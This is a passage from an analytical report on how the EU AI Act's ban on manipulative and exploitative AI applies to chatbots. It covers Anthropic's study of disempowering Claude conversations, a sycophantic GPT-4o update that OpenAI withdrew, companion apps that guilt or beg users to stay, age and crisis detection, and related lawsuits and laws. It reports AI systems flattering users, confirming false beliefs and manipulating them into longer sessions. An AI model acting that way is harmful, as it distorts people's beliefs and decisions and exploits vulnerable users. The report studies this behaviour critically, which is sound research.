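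The screening step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such a person. This exclusion makes sense for their question, but it leaves out people who use Claude to manipulate others. The sample covers only consumer traffic, so it would not have included a lender's loan chatbot running on Claude through a business account.

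### The seven ratings

Three of the ratings concern what might happen to the user. Reality distortion potential arises when Claude could lead someone to believe something false. Value-judgement distortion potential arises when someone leaves moral judgements to Claude, so that its values may replace their own. Action distortion potential arises when someone hands Claude decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to an estranged parent.

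The other four ratings cover "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make distortion more likely but which are not distortions themselves. Higher ratings were mostly associated with more distortion. The rates below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
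| Value-judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or divine authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
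| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Under the written instructions for these ratings, the rater considers the stakes and the user's behavior as well as the model's wording. In one example, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon with 85% accuracy and wants to invest their life savings. If the model calls that accuracy impressive and suggests the user may have an edge, the conversation is rated as having severe reality distortion potential. The same flattery about a harmless hobby would rate lower because less is at stake. Role-play does not count if the user knows it is role-play, and the rating is usually lower if the user keeps questioning the model's claims.

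Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Outright fabrication was rare. Typically, the user brought a suspicion or theory, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on the answer. The false or overconfident claims were most often about what someone else thought or felt. In value-judgement distortion, Claude usually judged people in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner "toxic". In action distortion, Claude mostly wrote complete messages that the user seemed ready to send unchanged.

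Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all traffic, which is one reason the overall rates are so low.

### How far the ratings matched a person's

To check Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched the person's in 74.29% of cases and were within one level in 96.29%. The researchers included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none.

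Coming within one level is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The standard also accepts a rating of "severe" instead of "moderate", although the headline rates depend on that distinction.

Anthropic separately tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. The model discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. If it did the same with ordinary traffic, the published rates for those levels are somewhat too low. Because the test assumes Opus's ratings are correct, it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

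The results contain some visible mistakes. The conversations rated for authority projection included a group in which users ordered Claude to call them "Master", which reverses the roles. Moderate authority projection was also rarer than severe, which is odd. Tamkin and colleagues had already found strange errors in Anthropic's ordinary safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal data and the usage policy bans tracking people. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

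### When only one conversation in 1,300 is a real case

Suppose a provider has 1.3 million conversations, of which 1,000 show severe reality distortion potential, which is about the published rate. Its classifier catches 95% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless conversations (its specificity). Both percentages are assumptions, since Sharma and colleagues report neither measure for their own pipeline. The table compares this classifier with one whose specificity is 99.9%, assuming a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag.

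| | 95% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 64,950 | 1,299 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.4% | 42% |
| Time to review every flag | 5,492 hours | 187 hours |

With the first classifier, automatic blocking would interrupt 68 harmless conversations for every real case it stopped. Many of the people cut off would be going through a divorce or an illness and getting reasonable help. Even with the second classifier, most blocks would be mistakes. A false positive would do little damage if the response were milder, such as having the model mention another explanation for the neighbour's behaviour.

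It is realistic for people to do 187 hours of review, but not to review every flag from a popular chatbot. In Sharma and colleagues' illustration of 100 million conversations a day, the better classifier would produce about 173,000 flags a day, enough to keep 1,800 people reading for eight hours. The reviewers would be reading some of the most private conversations on the service and still couldn't see what happened to the person afterwards.

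Clio's design reflects this conflict between privacy and enforcement. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company takes no automated action based solely on Clio's clusters, which seems the right rule given the arithmetic.

A provider can raise the share of correct flags by scanning only the kinds of conversation where problems are common. If 8% of relationship conversations had moderate or severe potential, even the weaker classifier's flags would be correct about 62% of the time. But scanning only those conversations would miss the user with the Bitcoin theory, whose conversation is about money.

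False positives also affect the estimate of how common the problem is. The published figure does show that Anthropic's pipeline is much more specific than 95%. Only about 0.077% of conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion, so at most about that share can have been false positives, and the specificity must be at least 99.92%. But that bound leaves open how many of the flags were correct. The true rate follows from the flag rate by this formula:

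true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.99%, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,400, close to the published rate. If the specificity were 99.95% instead, the true rate would be about 1 in 3,500. A test on 50 conversations can't distinguish these two specificities. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, someone would have to label about 30,000 harmless conversations and find no false positives.

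Checking a random sample of the roughly 1,140 conversations rated severe would take much less work, and would show directly what share of those ratings was right. The researchers did not read users' conversations without permission, so they couldn't easily do this with the main sample, but they could have done more of it with the conversations that users send in as feedback. They warn against treating their figures as precise estimates, and the severe ratings probably support only a rough estimate of somewhere around one in a thousand conversations, possibly a good deal less.

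### Potential, harm and users who ask for it

Sharma and colleagues measure the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows harm itself. Whether a message was a mistake depends on what its sender really values and on what happened after they sent it. They compare Claude's position to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their illness. This gives the doctor power that may harm the patient, depending on how the doctor uses it.

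Some users did reveal what had happened. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had apparently ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. About 0.018% contained signs of an action that did not fit the user's values, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted and the user later regretted. Some of these users said the words "weren't me". The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, since most people who regret a message won't return to the chatbot to say so. That is plausible if the classifiers produced few false positives, but the researchers had tuned these classifiers on only a handful of real examples.

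For Article 5, the study is mainly evidence about how a system behaves. It can't show material distortion in the legal sense because it has no comparison group to indicate what people would have decided without Claude. It provides some evidence about harm in individual conversations, but not enough to judge how often that harm was significant.

The users' active role in these conversations is harder to fit into the law. Anthropic stresses that users are "not being passively manipulated". They ask "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accept the answer. The ban in point (a) was written for systems that steer the user. When Claude agrees that a user's partner is a narcissist, it has no plan for the relationship, and the user may have been about to leave anyway.

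But the user's request does not fully settle whether the ban applies. The European Commission counts the forming of opinions and beliefs among the things that a technique can impair, and deception need not be intended. If someone asks whether their neighbours are spying on them and Claude replies "CONFIRMED", Claude is confidently claiming something it has no way of knowing, and the claim could easily change what the person does next. Severe reality distortion therefore comes closest to the ban, more as deception than as manipulation. The drafted messages are much further from it because the user asked for a text and got one.

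The Commission's allowance for hallucinations seems a weaker defence for sycophancy than for an isolated factual error, because a model's tendency to agree with users recurs across many conversations and training may have rewarded it.

The vulnerability rating is only a rough guide to point (b). It includes isolation and relationship crises, which point (b) does not cover on their own, and it does not measure exploitation. Many of the people it flags will be in a crisis that Claude handled well.

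Running such a scan can also change a company's legal position. The Commission wants authorities to consider information about a system's real-life effects and to ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A provider that has measured these patterns can hardly call them unforeseeable, so its response to them becomes the issue. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to run such scans.

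### Thumbs-up as a warning sign

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also sends its text to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up.

Approval fell below average when the conversation contained signs of a distorted action or value judgement. This is partly a result of the method, because the classifiers counted expressions of regret among those signs. The result for value judgements is also uncertain, because the researchers found no confirmed example to test that classifier on. More worryingly, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, so the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to complain.

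People who click these buttons are not typical users, and their rating covers the whole conversation rather than a particular reply. We also don't know how they would have rated a more careful answer. In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common during 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people giving feedback may also have changed.

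Approval matters beyond monitoring because developers also train models on it. They often build a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and then reward the chatbot for answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common among its picks as the sets grew.

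The share of these answers barely changed. Users seemed to like them, but this preference model neither favored nor penalized them. The LLM that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave user approval more weight when training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

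OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

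Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

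The user trial was very unlikely to catch this fault, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the model had become too good at getting people to like it. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

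OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* notes that OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which is much less sycophantic. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for user engagement, which would be harder to excuse than a badly weighted signal. Article 5 could apply in either case if its other conditions are met.

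Withdrawing a model avoids much of the base-rate problem. OpenAI only had to work out that the new version behaved worse than the old one, not which users the flattery had harmed. Even a flawed classifier can help with that comparison. If it flags 0.08% of conversations with one version and 0.16% with the next, the second is probably worse even if many of the flags are wrong, provided that the users are similar and the classifier errs equally often on both. Monitoring like Anthropic's is therefore better suited to comparing model versions than to picking out individual conversations.

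### Sycophancy research in 2026

Later research suggests the ChatGPT update was an extreme case of a general tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the stage of training meant to make models helpful and safe, increased sycophancy. Larger models and models trained to reason resisted it better. The paper also covers an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Stating an opinion reliably produces agreement, and claiming to be an expert adds almost nothing.

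*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for people's well-being, describes how this might happen. If the people who label training data reward affirmation, the model learns to confuse emotional support with agreement. Training models to be warm can also reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A company that sells a friendly chatbot may therefore need to test the friendliness itself.

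There is also experimental evidence that sycophancy changes what people are willing to do. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) studied real conflicts between people and found that those who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship. This is closer to material distortion than anything in Anthropic's transcripts, although an unrepaired quarrel will often fall short of significant harm.

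Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of Claude, but that reducing it further won't be enough, because users also hand over their judgement by choice. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on how people fare in the long run instead of their immediate satisfaction, and having the assistant check in with users periodically. Either would require following the same person across many conversations. They analysed each conversation in isolation, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time. Better evidence of regret would therefore probably require storing more of what people confide to a chatbot.

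## Companion chatbots and vulnerable users

Anthropic found the greatest potential for distortion in conversations about relationships and personal life, and companion apps are built around such conversations. Products such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai let people talk for months to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. The companies behind them earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. People often turn to these apps out of loneliness, and some users are children. The ban on exploiting vulnerability in point (b) of Article 5 should apply to companion apps if it applies to any mass-market chatbot.

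### Which vulnerabilities count

Point (b) covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The European Parliament had the last of these added to the Commission's original proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Grief, like loneliness, falls outside the list because anyone can suffer it. To act against an app for exploiting a widow's grief, an authority would therefore have to use point (a) and prove that the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impaired her ability to decide.

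Point (b) still protects many lonely people on other grounds. A lonely 14-year-old or 85-year-old may be vulnerable because of age. Long-lasting depression may count as a disability, though ordinary grief in the weeks after a death probably would not.

Whether point (b) applies is less clear when an app treats all users alike. The Guidelines' examples under point (b) include a toy that draws children into increasingly risky challenges and a therapy chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities. Both products are made for the group they exploit. A companion chatbot that tells every departing user it will be miserable without them is not made for a particular group, even if the line works best on children. Since the line would also work on adults, point (a) seems the better fit. Point (b) becomes more plausible if the company markets the character to children,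 or learns that children respond more strongly and keeps the line.

### The Commission's position in 2026

One member state asked whether the Act's high-risk list should include self-help chatbots, which offer mental-health support without being medical devices. In its 2026 review, the European Commission replied that the bans in points (a) and (b) "potentially" cover the most harmful ones already. It also said that companion chatbots may be banned if they manipulate, deceive or harmfully exploit vulnerability, and it believes the bans cover the worst forms of addictive design.

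This mostly restates the legal conditions. The Commission named no product and gave no threshold, so a company can't tell from the review whether its own app is lawful.

The Act imposes few duties on companion apps that fall outside the ban. A chatbot marketed as treatment for a particular condition is likely to be a medical device, and one that recognises emotions may be high-risk, but the Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit no high-risk category. The main remaining duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission chose to monitor these products and collect more evidence before proposing any change.

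### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The best-known evidence on manipulation by these apps comes from Harvard Business School. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o simulate a user who chats for four exchanges and then says goodbye, and they collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six popular apps.

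On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The 37.4% average gives each app equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. It also covers only users who say goodbye, and farewells appeared in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations.

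The researchers tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
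| Plain goodbye | – | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13.4% | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer first | 19.8% | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 21.1% | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 |

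The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Another tactic, ignoring the goodbye, was too rare to test. Every tactic in the table kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The researchers' headline increase of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the pushier replies also made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a review of 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, so some of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave politely.

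In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the app. Begging and grabbing made them much more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The hint had no significant effect on either inclination, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would drop the begging but not the hint, which kept people chatting longest.

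### What the goodbye study proves in law

For point (a), the study provides good evidence of a technique and some evidence of an effect on behaviour, because replies were randomly assigned. The evidence that the technique appreciably impaired users' ability to make an informed decision is weaker, since someone enticed to stay another minute to hear "one more thing" still knows they can leave.

The study doesn't show significant harm. The most effective reply took about 82 seconds of people's time. Someone who lost that much every day would lose about eight hours in a year, which is annoying but hardly a significant harm. A case would need evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, and researchers would have to follow users for months to get it. The study also provides little evidence on point (b), because the experiments recruited adults from the general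 population and did not compare vulnerable groups with others.

De Freitas and colleagues believe that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but their own figures leave room for doubt about intent. The most common tactic in the apps, complaining that the user is leaving too soon, was among the least effective in the experiment, and the most effective one was fairly rare. A company that had tuned its replies to keep people chatting would probably have used the more effective tactics more often. The models may have learned clingy dialogue from romantic fiction and role-play. That would not excuse the companies, since Article 5 also covers unintended effects.

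### Age estimation

Special protections for children depend on knowing which users are children. Asking for a date of birth is easy but does almost nothing to stop a child who wants to get in. A company can instead check an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from account activity, such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use the service. OpenAI began inferring age this way in ChatGPT in January 2026. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT gives the user the version for teenagers until they prove they are an adult.

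Facial age estimation has the best public error figures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in 2024. The best was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. This accuracy is enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out more minors but forces many young adults to show a document.

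According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by US states, Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, including 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Suppose one in ten of the remaining 19.5 million also belonged to a minor, and an age model caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of adults. It would find about 1.76 million minors and miss 195,000. It would also flag nearly 880,000 adults, a third of everyone it flagged.

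Those adults would then have to send a selfie or an identity document to an app that may already hold their most intimate conversations. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to dispute an age decision. Minors can also avoid the check by borrowing an older person's face, document or account, or by moving to an app that doesn't check.

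### Detecting suicidal talk

A crisis detector scans messages for signs that a user may be thinking of suicide or self-harm. The app can then show a crisis line number, switch the model to a more careful mode or pass the conversation to a person. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI announced new measures in 2026 to point such users to mental-health support.

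OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,425 of the 1,500 at risk and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The detector's rates are assumptions, because companies rarely publish the sensitivity and specificity of their detectors on live traffic.

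That accuracy is acceptable for showing a message with a telephone number, which does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, but it is much too low for calling the police automatically. OpenAI has people review a case before it alerts a teenager's parents. Predicting what someone will do is also much harder than detecting what they have said. A 2019 review in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Belsher and colleagues found that, for most of the statistical models it examined, no more than 1% of the people flagged as at risk of dying by suicide went on to do so.

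Distress is particularly hard to detect in companion apps because users play characters, so dark talk may be fiction, and real distress may be presented as fiction. People also hint, or use slang the detector misses. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which are central to companion apps. Detection helps only if the chatbot then responds well. In earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite, companion chatbots often responded inadequately, and sometimes harmfully, when users disclosed a crisis.

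The detector is highly intrusive because it has to read everything. Its flags are also sensitive health data, and a list of users who have talked about suicide could do great damage if it leaked.

### Break reminders

A break reminder is a timer with a message, and the only data it needs is the session length. It doesn't classify anyone, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, but people ignore it.

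The best figures on break reminders come from TikTok. In October 2024, Kentucky Public Radio and NPR reported on internal documents describing a test of a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A reminder could work better or worse in a chatbot conversation than in a short video feed. But this drop is so small that a company should have to show that its own reminder does more before counting it as a safeguard.

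Users can dismiss the message or carry on from another account or device. A timer that measures unbroken sessions will also miss someone who chats for twenty minutes at a time throughout the day.

### Limits on romantic and retention messages

A company can train its model to avoid romance with minors, filter the model's output, or stop offering minors open-ended chat. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. Filters have to distinguish romance from ordinary affection, and no standard public test measures how well they do this. Users get around filters by using innuendo, chatting with characters that other users have made, or switching apps.

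These limits can also hurt people. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. A company that has encouraged an attachment can't safely end it overnight, which is an argument for setting the limit before people become attached.

Retention messages are easier to control because they follow a recognisable event, the user's farewell. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells using a list of 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". An app could use a similar list and answer each farewell with a plain goodbye. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, which suggests that this is achievable. Given that sample size, its true rate of manipulative replies is very probably below 1.5%.

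Judging free-form replies would be harder. Two of the study's authors agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, but they had written the categories themselves. "Before you go, one more thing" could be manipulative, or it could introduce a reminder to take medicine. A fixed goodbye avoids this problem but is less warm. It adds little intrusion because the app needs to read only the user's last message. However, it doesn't help most users, who leave without saying goodbye, and an app can still send them a notification an hour later.

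### California's SB 243

California has written several of these features into law. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have and publish a protocol against suicidal and self-harm content that includes referral to a crisis service.

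If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a reminder at least every three hours that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar but shorter law, in force since November 2025.

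Compliance with such rules is easy to check. An inspector can open an account as a teenager, chat for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. Under Article 5, the inspector would have to show that a technique led the user to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and link that decision to significant harm.

An operator can comply with every rule and still run a harmful product. SB 243 requires reminders whether or not they work. Its duties to minors depend on what the operator knows, which gives a company some reason not to find out who is a minor. The law also doesn't cover the goodbye messages. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

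The EU ban could reach a tactic that legislators did not foresee, but only once it becomes seriously harmful. Neither law therefore seems to cover manipulative goodbyes. EU consumer law may suit them better. The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may cover manipulative and addictive design with or without AI, and its 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. Under the directive, an authority would not have to prove significant harm.

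### The Italian case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika two years before Article 5 applied. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the US company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing and had given users inadequate information. It also found that Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no age check when the order was made. The age check Luka added later was still deficient, and the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trains its model.

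The concern was much the same as in point (b), but data protection law required far less proof. The Garante could see from outside that the app didn't require proof of age. It didn't have to show that Replika had changed anyone's decisions or harmed a particular child. The fine therefore doesn't set a precedent for what counts as exploitation under the AI Act.

### The US cases against Character.AI

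In the United States, families have brought the main cases. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The suit alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A federal judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025.

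In January 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that the company and Google, a co-defendant because of its ties to the start-up, had agreed to settle that suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to ABC 17 News, the settlement also includes the company's two founders and covers four cases besides Garcia's. The terms were not public. Because of the settlements, no jury in these cases will decide whether a chatbot caused the harm, which is also the hardest question under Article 5.

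Kentucky sued the company and its founders a day after the settlement news. By October, it was the only state whose attorney general had sued. Other attorneys general were investigating and had tried unsuccessfully to negotiate terms with the company.

Character Technologies then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A US bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but usually not government enforcement. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Such a sale could leave people with claims competing for the sale money instead of suing the new owner.

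Forty attorneys general filed a notice with the court two days after the bankruptcy. They called the company's restrictions on minors voluntary and incomplete, and warned that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The ban on open-ended chat protects only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors and, according to Bot Mutiny, doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The states want any buyer to keep crisis safeguards, remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and use age checks that go beyond a declared birthday.

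The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The new owner will receive users' chat histories so that the service can continue, but the company has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Keeping that promise depends on accurate age records, and the states believe that the company probably classed a significant amount of minors' data as adult because it had no adequate age check from 2022 to 2025. The conversations of a child who gave a false birthday in 2023 may therefore be sold along with those of adults.

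### Proof from a company's own experiments

Companies often test changes by showing different versions to randomly chosen users, which gives them a comparison that families and regulators lack. For example, one version of a companion app might reply plainly when users say goodbye, while another sends messages begging them to stay.

With 100,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, close to what De Freitas and colleagues found for the hint, such a test would have a margin of error under one second. A company with millions of users could measure the effect in an afternoon. It could also measure the effect separately for teenagers, and if they proved more susceptible, that would be direct evidence for point (b).

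The Commission has already relied on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, along with outside research, in its case about the app's addictive design. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its investigators believed that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

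These findings are provisional, and TikTok can contest them or offer changes before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The legal test is easier to meet than Article 5's, because the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks whether or not anyone can prove harm to a particular person. Those duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, more than most companion apps are likely to have.

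The Amazon Prime case went further and ended with Amazon paying. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 for signing people up to Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. The FTC alleged that managers had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would hurt the company's results. Business Insider had earlier cited internal documents showing that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Iliad was introduced.

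Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds, which began that November. Amazon also had to offer a clear button to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel.

Amazon's records were useful partly because the harm was a subscription fee, which appears in the same database as the clicks. A companion app's records would show longer sessions and late nights, but not whether a teenager was failing at school or had stopped seeing friends. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. To prove significant harm, an authority could compare users who were randomly given different versions, and ask them or their parents, with consent,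 about sleep, mood and friendships. The company would have to keep the list of who received which version, and the authority would have to request it before it was deleted.

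## Account bans at AI providers and how users hide a purpose

An AI provider can close a customer's account for manipulating people without proving that anyone was harmed, because the customer has accepted its usage policy. A family that sues a chatbot company has a harder task, since it must show what the chatbot did to a child. The provider's difficulty is finding the right account among many millions, because customers who know they are breaking the rules try to look like everybody else.

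### What three usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to the wording of Article 5. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", which nearly matches point (a) but does not require significant harm. It also bans practices that exploit people, "including" on the basis of age, disability or a social or economic situation, and gives predatory lending as an example. Because those grounds are not the only ones covered, a customer who exploits grief or loneliness could lose its account even though point (b) would not apply.

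OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and broader. They prohibit customers from using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, but do not define these terms.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause specifically on manipulation, vulnerability or social scoring. A chatbot that pressures people with true statements might comply with it. However, Google forbids customers to break the law, so in the EU its contract indirectly includes Article 5, along with the requirement of significant harm.

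| | Article 5 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
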